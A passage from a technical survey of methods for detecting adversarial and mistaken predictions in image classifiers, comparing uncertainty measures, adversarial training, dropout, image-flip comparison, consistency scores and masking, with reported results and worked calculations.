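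In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) ran PGD against four networks of this family, all trained without attacked images. They measured how well low uncertainty identified correct answers, using the area under the precision-recall curve. On CIFAR-10, with image changes of up to 0.5 in Euclidean length, the area fell from 0.93 to 0.38 for a Prior Network and from 0.98 to 0.10 for an evidential network. Part of this drop reflects lost accuracy, because the area expected by chance equals the share of answers that are correct.

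The uncertainty measures did not reliably detect the attacked images either, even when the changes were large. In one example, an image of a frog was classified as a deer or a bird with about the same precision as before the attack, or higher, even though the attack was designed only to change the label. Two of the four networks did better against FGSM, which Kopetzki and colleagues take as a sign that uncertainty can detect weak attacks. Predicting a distribution over probabilities is therefore not enough by itself, and Malinin and Gales probably got better results largely because they trained on attacked images.

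*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) applies evidential learning to the detector instead of the classifier. It combines a network trained to recognise types of attack, five measures of how predictions and features vary when the image changes slightly, and an evidential network that takes those five measures as input. The evidential network classifies an image as clean or as one of five kinds of attack, so its uncertainty is about the type of attack, not the object in the picture.

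On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, AEGIS had an AUROC of 0.961 for FGSM, 0.942 for PGD, and 0.883 for rotations and other geometric changes. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and a standard set of strong attacks called AutoAttack, Boughdiri and colleagues give only a range, about 0.84 to 0.86. Replacing the evidential output with softmax lowered the overall AUROC from 0.921 to 0.858.

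The training procedure is hard to follow. Boughdiri and colleagues write that the evidential network learned only from clean images, which would give it no examples of the five attacks it has to identify. All the attacks targeted the image classifier. Some were generated on other networks, and some combined PGD with rotation or scaling, but none used the detector's output to search for adversarial images. The results therefore apply to attackers who are unaware of the detector.

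### Certainty after adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training set so that the classifier learns to get them right. It also affects the classifier's certainty. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from a public leaderboard with normally trained networks of the same architectures.

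The adversarially trained networks were generally less certain than the ordinary ones, especially when they were wrong. Under PGD, the ordinary CIFAR networks were more certain when wrong than when right, so certainty failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. It did separate them in the adversarially trained networks, which were not more certain when wrong. Zhang and colleagues' argument about margins may explain this, if adversarial training makes the margin change more slowly with the image.

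Lower certainty does not always make mistakes easier to detect. Two of the network designs had low certainty in almost all their predictions, right or wrong, with or without adversarial training. On unaltered CIFAR images, certainty distinguished mistakes from correct predictions about equally well in adversarially trained and ordinary networks. On unaltered ImageNet images, it did so best in the ordinary network, though Grabinski and colleagues had only a few networks to compare.

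Grabinski and colleagues also tried Square Attack, which makes random changes without using gradients. Certainty detected the attacked images almost as well in ordinary networks as in adversarially trained ones. They infer that adversarial training overfits to the gradient-based attacks it uses. The result may also be partly due to when the attack stops. By their description, Square Attack stops when the label flips, which leaves the image near the decision boundary, where even an ordinary network is uncertain.

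The downsampling method and activation function also mattered. A network that shrank its feature maps differently, and another that used a learnable alternative to ReLU, had high certainty on right answers and low certainty on wrong ones, even under attack. The evidence on activation functions comes from that one network, because all the others on the leaderboard used ReLU.

### Teaching certainty to fall along the attack

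Adversarial training asks for full certainty in the correct label everywhere within the limit ε. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that this gives the network no useful guidance beyond ε, where attackers often find high-certainty errors. Their method asks for certainty that falls as the image changes. Half of each training batch is clean. For the other half, an attack searches within ε for the highest certainty in any wrong class, and the target probability of the correct class is then

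λ + (1 − λ)/K, where λ = (1 − largest pixel change / ε)¹⁰

and K is the number of classes. Each wrong class has a target of (1 − λ)/K. For ten classes, the targets for the correct class are as follows.

| Largest pixel change, as a share of ε | λ | Target for the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

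When an image has been changed by half the permitted amount, all ten classes have practically equal probability. The network can extend this uncertainty beyond ε more easily than it can extend high certainty in one class. Along a line from a handwritten 2 to a 7, for example, its output quickly became uncertain and stayed uncertain until close to the 7. A network with standard adversarial training remained highly certain even on the meaningless images in between.

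Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to accept 99% of correctly classified clean images, then attacked every network with several methods. Most of these attacks took the detector into account by maximising certainty in a wrong class. For each image, the researchers counted the worst result across all attacks. The next table gives error rates for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Under attack, the error rate is the share of wrong answers among images that passed the threshold.

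| Dataset and training | Clean images, no rejection | Pixel change up to 0.03 | Pixel change up to 0.06 | Euclidean change up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 3.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 3.4% | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% |
| SVHN, confidence-calibrated | 2.9% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.6% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
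| CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated | 10.1% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% |

The training attacks used only the 0.03 pixel limit. Within that limit, the new method beat adversarial training on SVHN and did slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Its main advantage was against the Euclidean attacks, which neither method had trained on. On CIFAR-10 it failed almost completely when the pixel limit doubled, so the low certainty did not extend as far as on SVHN. Neither FGSM nor the Carlini-Wagner attack was tested.

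The new method also reduced accuracy less than adversarial training did. On CIFAR-10, the clean error rate rose from 8.3% to 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues illustrate the reason with two images from different classes that are exactly ε apart. In adversarial training, the network is trained to be fully certain of both labels at each image, so at best it misclassifies only the rarer one. The new method trains the network to have little certainty at distance ε, so it can classify both images correctly as long as neither is much rarer than the other.

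The measured error rate of the confidence-calibrated network depended heavily on how thoroughly it was attacked. On SVHN, the best single attack produced an error rate of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each image over 84 attack runs raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the same step raised the error rate only from 52.1% to 56.0%. The new method makes high-certainty errors harder to find but doesn't remove them, so testing with a single attack would have made it look much safer than it was.

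## Repeating the prediction: dropout and small changes to the image

A detector can get more information than a single set of logits by running the network several times with small disturbances and checking whether the answer changes. It can disturb the network, for instance by switching off some units at random, or the image, by flipping, blurring or partly covering it. An attack fits its changes to a specific network and an exact arrangement of pixels, so a wrong answer that looks certain may change when either is disturbed.

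*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reports that replacing every pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it removed the error in 80% of smallest-change Carlini-Wagner (C&W) images. Attacked images needed about three times as much distortion to still cause an error after the blur. But an attacker who expects the blur can treat it as one more layer of the network, and then needs no extra distortion.

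### Dropout as a source of disagreement

Dropout is a training method that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, left it on and ran each image through the network 50 times, with different units missing each time. They scored the disagreement between the runs as

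U = average over the runs of (p₁² + p₂² + …) − (p̄₁² + p̄₂² + …)

where pₖ is the probability of class k in one run and p̄ₖ is its average over all the runs. U equals the variance of each class's probability across the runs, summed over the classes. The next table works it out for two runs on one image.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cat | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
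| Probability of dog | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Sum of the squares in the column | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The average of 0.82 and 0.58 is 0.70, so U = 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18. If both runs had given cat 0.6 and dog 0.4, the average certainty would be the same but U would be zero. A typical clean image might get a cat probability of 0.99 in one run and 0.97 in the other, which gives U = 0.0002.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* re-tested this detector with 30 runs per image and found that using more than 20 made little difference. It flagged any image with a U above 0.02. With two runs and two classes, U exceeds 0.02 when each class's probability differs by more than 0.2 between the runs. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of images attacked with FGSM or JSMA, which alters a few chosen pixels, with a false positive rate below 1%. When the attacker used C&W without knowing about the detector,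 it caught 75% of the attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knew about the detector defeated it, but the paper still rates it the most effective of the ten methods tested.

Plain certainty may detect C&W images about as well as dropout with a thirtieth of the passes, judging by Pang and colleagues' AUROC of 0.995 on CIFAR-10. The re-test gives no false positive rate for dropout on CIFAR-10, so the two methods are hard to compare exactly.

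### Dropout also depends on where the attack stops

Feinman and colleagues measured how often an attack raised an image's U above the original's. They ran iterative FGSM in two ways, once stopping at the first wrong label and once continuing for a fixed number of steps, well past the decision boundary. They used the version of the C&W attack designed to alter as few pixels as possible.

| Attack | U rises, MNIST | U rises, CIFAR-10 |
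|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Iterative FGSM, stops at the first wrong label | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Iterative FGSM, continues past the boundary | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| C&W, few pixels | 98.5% | 92.9% |

When the iterative attack continued past the decision boundary on CIFAR-10, U rose for only 4% of the images. A threshold that flags high values would therefore reject the clean original before the attacked copy in most pairs. If the wrong class leads by much more than dropout shifts the logits, every run gives the same wrong answer with high certainty.

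U cannot exceed 1 minus the square of the average certainty. An image with an average certainty of 0.99 across the runs therefore has a U of at most 0.0199, which is below the 0.02 threshold, so the detector accepts it whatever its label.

Feinman and colleagues knew that dropout would miss some attacks and combined it with the kernel density detector. The density score fell for 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images attacked well past the boundary, where U failed. A logistic regression on both scores had an AUROC of 0.954 on these images, but only 0.722 on FGSM images. Its overall AUROC was 0.926 on MNIST and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. The negatives included images with random noise as well as clean ones, which made the task harder, but the regression had been trained on examples of the same attacks, which made it easier.

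In *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) followed one image as they raised the limit ε for an iterative attack. The variance across dropout runs rose until about the ε where the predicted label changed, then fell. They also measured AUROCs on whole test sets, again with 50 runs and with noisy images among the negatives.

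| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.12 | MNIST, ε = 0.30 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| PGD | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C&W | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

On MNIST, the two iterative attacks became much harder to detect with the larger ε, as the single image suggested. C&W images stayed easy to detect because that attack stops at the decision boundary even when it is allowed more distortion.

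The CIFAR-10 results for the iterative attacks seem to contradict Feinman and colleagues' 4%, possibly because Tuna and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the scores of clean and attacked images. A regression can learn to flag low values instead of high ones, so an AUROC of 0.89 may mean that the attacked images had unusually little disagreement. An engineer who sets a threshold in advance has to choose whether to flag high or low values, and a detector that flags low values would miss C&W images.

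### Which measure of uncertainty carries the signal

The most obvious way to summarise the runs is the entropy of their average probabilities, but Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argue that it does not distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones, the two cases that Prior Networks are designed to separate. A handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 gives high entropy even if the network was trained on many like it. If attacked images lie away from natural ones, only unfamiliarity suggests an attack.

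Mutual information separates the two here as well, with the dropout runs replacing a Prior Network's distribution. In the cat and dog example, the averages of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.673. The two runs have entropies of 0.325 and 0.611, which average 0.468, so the mutual information is 0.673 − 0.468 = 0.205. For a second image on which both runs gave 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy would still be 0.673, but the mutual information would be zero. An entropy threshold would flag both images, although the runs agree completely on the second.

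Smith and Gal also explain why U works even though Feinman and colleagues did not derive it from mutual information. Mutual information is the average of p ln p over the runs, minus p̄ ln p̄, summed over the classes. If each logarithm ln p is replaced with its simplest approximation, p − 1, the remaining terms cancel and leave the average of p² minus p̄², summed over the classes, which is U. In the example, U is 0.18 and the mutual information is 0.205.

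Neither measure reliably detects wrong answers given with high certainty. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction, because entropy cannot be negative. An attack that makes one class very likely lowers that entropy and therefore keeps the mutual information low too. With two possible classes and an average certainty of 0.999, the mutual information is at most 0.008.

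Dropout also only approximates the uncertainty it is meant to measure. Smith and Gal used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them, to map a dropout network's uncertainty over a plane of possible MNIST images. The map had gaps, places far from any training image where the network was still confident. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack that exploits these gaps without using gradients. The attacker lays a grid over such a plane, measures the network's certainty at each point, and collects meaningless images with high certainty. A method of estimating uncertainty that takes much more computation did not have the same gaps. Combining several dropout networks removed some of them, and did so better than combining several ordinary networks.

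### Comparing an image with its mirror image

Bahat and colleagues change the image instead of the network. Their detector runs the classifier on the original image and on a changed copy, usually flipped left to right, and computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities. The divergence is the sum over classes of p ln(p/q), where p is a class's probability for the original and q is its probability for the copy. The detector flags the image if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

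Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat gets 0.99 for dog and 0.01 for cat, and its mirror image gets 0.10 for dog and 0.90 for cat. The divergence is 2.22. A clean photograph might get 0.99 for cat and its mirror image 0.97, a divergence of 0.009. Both unflipped images have a certainty of 0.99, so no certainty threshold can separate them.

Flipping an image can help detect errors even in classifiers trained on flipped images, as many are. Bahat and colleagues point out that such training rewards the right label for each version separately and does not force the outputs to match on any particular image. They tested CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with and without flips and found no meaningful difference in detection.

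For C&W attacks with κ = 0 that aimed for any wrong class, flipping the image gave AUROCs of 0.936 and 0.976 on two CIFAR-10 networks and 0.966 on ImageNet. Zooming in by 5% worked almost as well, and changing the brightness curve worked slightly less well. Combining several changes gave about the same results as using one.

Plain certainty can match these figures at κ = 0, but the comparison's advantage appears as κ increases. Dropout and certainty both got much worse, while the comparison kept its AUROC close to 1 on ImageNet at κ = 8. On CIFAR-10, the comparison's AUROC stayed high well after the other two methods had fallen to chance. Evidently, a wrong answer with a large logit margin often lost that margin when the image was flipped.

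The comparison helped much less with ordinary mistakes. The next table gives AUROCs for networks with ordinary training.

| Method | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.842 |
| Dropout | 0.803 | 0.834 | not tested |
| Divergence between image and copy | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.852 |
| Small network trained on the logits of six versions | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

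The small network in the last row takes the logits of the image and five altered copies and learns to predict whether the answer is wrong. It did better than the divergence on all three datasets, but it needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers. Bahat and colleagues recommend it only for ordinary mistakes, because an attacker could probably fool a trained detector more easily than a simple formula.

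Bahat and colleagues also tested an attacker on ImageNet who knew the detector and aimed for a particular wrong class. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, this attacker evaded the detector on 93% to 100% of images, depending on which image change the detector used, and the extra distortion was imperceptible. They then divided the logits by a temperature of about 0.15 before computing the divergence. With flipping, the evasion rate fell to 53%, and the distortion became clearly visible. The largest change to a pixel averaged 51 levels on the 0–255 scale, compared with 12 for an attacker who ignored the detector.

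Bahat and colleagues suggest that a low temperature makes evasion harder because it concentrates the comparison on the few leading classes. The attack may also have failed for lack of a useful gradient, as earlier attacks did on networks trained with defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by 0.12, the value used with flipping, multiplies them by more than eight and pushes most probabilities close to 0 or 1, where softmax is nearly flat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* warns that the most obvious attack objective often makes a detector look much more robust than it is, and Bahat and colleagues took their objective from one of that paper's attacks on other detectors. Even with the low temperature, an attacker who would accept any wrong class did not need to make easily visible changes to the image.

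### Why consistency adds little on clean images

Kalita and Singh's consistency score, from October 2026, uses six altered copies of each image. They rotate it by 2 degrees, raise its brightness and its contrast by 10%, add weak noise, blur it slightly, and save it as a JPEG file of medium quality. The score is

consistency = ½ × (share of copies that keep the label) + ½ × (1 − average change in certainty)

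If five of the six copies keep the label and certainty changes by 0.06 on average, the score is ½ × 0.833 + ½ × 0.94 = 0.887. The second term compares only the highest probabilities, so a prediction that changes from 0.9 for cat to 0.9 for dog counts as no change in certainty.

This score was worse than certainty at detecting mistakes on clean images. Its AUROC was 0.819 on the convolutional networks with new last layers, compared with 0.876 for certainty, and 0.904 on the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.920. The share of copies that keep the label, used alone, had a lower AUROC of 0.700 on the first group. Among answers with a certainty of at least 0.90, that share was no better than chance.

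Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. For a copy to get a new label, some other class has to overtake the original winner. The winner's logit must fall and the rival's must rise by a combined amount at least equal to the logit margin, though either can contribute the whole amount. From this they prove that

logit margin ≤ √2 × length of the change in the logits

whenever the label flips. The length is Euclidean and covers all the classes. If the margin is 5, the most efficient flip lowers the winner by 2.5 and raises the rival by 2.5. The length of that change is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.54, and no shorter change can flip the label.

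A flip therefore depends on the margin, which the first pass already gives, and on how far the logits move. To test whether that distance helps detect errors beyond what the margin shows, Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by margin and compared right and wrong answers within each group. The distance separated them with an AUROC of 0.515, which is almost chance. Most images whose labels flip have small margins, so a threshold on certainty or margin already rejects them.

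The same inequality gives a guarantee that needs only one pass per new image. An engineer first runs the six changes on a set of unlabelled images and records √2 times the largest logit change for each image. The threshold is a value that is at least as large as about 95% of these results. If a new image's margin is above the threshold, the detector certifies that none of the six changes would flip its label. The probability that an image is certified and flips anyway is at most 5%, as long as new images come from the same source as the first set.

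In 84 runs, this rule certified 23% of the images on average, and only 0.02% of all images were certified but flipped. The network was right on 98.9% of the certified images and 82.6% of the others. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the rule certified only 1.2%. The guarantee covers only those six mild changes and does not rule out an attack.

Consistency added information when certainty was misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise, its AUROC for detecting mistakes was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than that of the logit margin. A score based on the blurred copy alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, so an answer that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. Learning to combine consistency with certainty required labelled examples of similar noise. A combination trained only on clean images improved detection by just 0.009.

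### Consistency under attack

An adversarial image also has misleading logits, so Kalita and Singh predicted that consistency would detect attacks better than certainty. They then tested this on the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, using PGD attacks that did not take the detector into account. The next table gives AUROCs for separating attacked images from clean ones.

| Score | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
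|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, all six copies | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Share of copies that keep the label | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency, noisy copy only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Drift of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |
| Distance from the training data | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |

At ε = 2/255, the consistency score reached an AUROC of 0.83, while certainty ranked attacked images the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 0.37. Consistency did better than certainty in all 42 runs at every ε. Feature drift, which measures how far the inputs to the last layer of each of the 14 networks move between an image and its six altered copies, did better still. These features can move a long way without changing the label or the certainty, so drift includes information that the consistency score leaves out.

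The choice of disturbance matters a great deal. With only the noisy copy, the AUROC fell to 0.061 at 8/255, because attacked images looked more stable than clean ones. The noise typically changed each colour value by about 2.5 levels on the 0–255 scale, probably too little to move an image that the attack had pushed deep into the wrong class. Blurring and JPEG compression smooth away fine patterns and may undo more of the attack. Even on clean images, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. JPEG compression altered the CIFAR-10 pixels half as much as the brightness change did, but it flipped 21.7% of the labels in the networks with new last layers, compared with 2.8% for the brightness change.

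The score in the last row, the Mahalanobis distance, needs no copies. It measures how far an image's features lie from the training data, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. It overtook consistency at 8/255.

Kalita and Singh then attacked four of the networks with a method designed to evade the detector. The attack tries to increase the loss for the correct label minus a weighted penalty, which applies when the six copies differ from the altered image in label or certainty. JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so the attack computes gradients as if compression left the image unchanged.

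| ε | Weight on stability | Attacks that change the label | AUROC of consistency for detecting attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With a penalty weight of 5, attacked images were more stable than clean ones, and detection fell far below chance, to an AUROC of 0.09. But the attack changed only 6% of the labels at 4/255, down from 98% without the penalty. The low AUROC is therefore less serious for the defender than it sounds, because most of the attacked images that the detector missed had kept their original label. Among the attacked images, consistency still ranked wrong answers below right ones with an AUROC of 0.86.

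The results are more worrying with a weight of 1, where 86% of the attacks at 8/255 succeeded and the AUROC was only 0.67. An attacker could also try several weights on each image and keep the best result, much as Stutz and colleagues took the worst case over many attacks. Kalita and Singh tested one objective with 20 steps and do not claim that the detector is robust.

### Covering part of the image

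Boughdiri and colleagues observe that most detectors that change the image rely on only a few measures of instability. *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes another. Its detector slides a small dark square across the image, runs the classifier at each position and averages the entropies of the outputs. It flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold, by default 0.1 bits. If only two classes have nonzero probability and the output is the same at every position, 0.1 bits corresponds to a certainty of about 0.987.

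The formula does not measure disagreement between positions, although Li and colleagues describe it as capturing changes of label. Suppose the network is fully certain of "dog" at half the positions and fully certain of "cat" at the other half. Every entropy is zero, so the average is zero and the detector accepts the image, even though the mutual information between position and label is the highest possible for two classes.

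They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network that was 96% accurate. The next table gives the results for a square 7 pixels wide. The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall, with equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Attack | Attacked images caught | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90.0% |
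| FGSM | 93% | 22% | 85.5% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76.0% |
| Iterative FGSM | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

JSMA and DeepFool, which stop near the decision boundary, were easiest to detect, while the iterative attacks that can go well past it were hardest. Li and colleagues found that the average entropies of PGD and iterative FGSM images closely resembled those of clean images. They did not test C&W, but smallest-change C&W images would probably be easy to detect, since DeepFool also looks for the nearest boundary.

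These results are somewhat optimistic because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best result, whereas a real detector needs one threshold for all attacks. The method also needs an accurate classifier. With a version of the same network that was only 80.8% accurate, detection accuracy fell to 65% for FGSM and 62% for PGD, because covering part of a clean image also made that network uncertain.

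Li and colleagues compare their 76% on PGD with about 47% for adversarial training, but the two figures measure different things. The 76% is the accuracy of sorting images into clean and attacked, where guessing gives 50%, while the 47% is the share of attacked images that a classifier still labels correctly. It would be more useful to compare the 76% with the accuracy of a detector that uses the entropy of the classifier's output on the uncovered image, because that would show how much the mask adds.

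### What the extra passes cost

The methods differ greatly in how often they run the classifier on each image.

| Method | Passes per image |
|---|---|
| Certainty, logit margin or the margin guarantee | 1 |
| Comparison with one flipped copy | 2 |
| Consistency score or feature drift | 7 |
| Sliding mask with 16 positions | 16 |
| Dropout | 30 to 50 |

In Li and colleagues' illustration, moving a 7×7-pixel mask across a CIFAR-10 image one pixel at a time would take 26 × 26 = 676 passes.

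The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time. Kalita and Singh measured slowdowns of 7.9 times for one network and 15.2 times for another, although both needed seven passes. Making the copies presumably adds to the time. Dropout can take less time than the table suggests. Feinman and colleagues applied it only after the last pooling layer, so the convolutional layers before that point give the same output in every run and need to run only once. But dropout requires access to the network's internals, while the flipped copy requires only the network's inputs and outputs.

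Running the extra passes only on answers that meet a certainty threshold would reduce the total number of passes only slightly. In the invented set of 10,000 images from the section on ordinary mistakes, a threshold of 0.90 rejects 1,350 answers and leaves 8,650 to check. With six extra passes for each of these, the total is 61,900 passes, 12% fewer than the 70,000 needed to check every answer.
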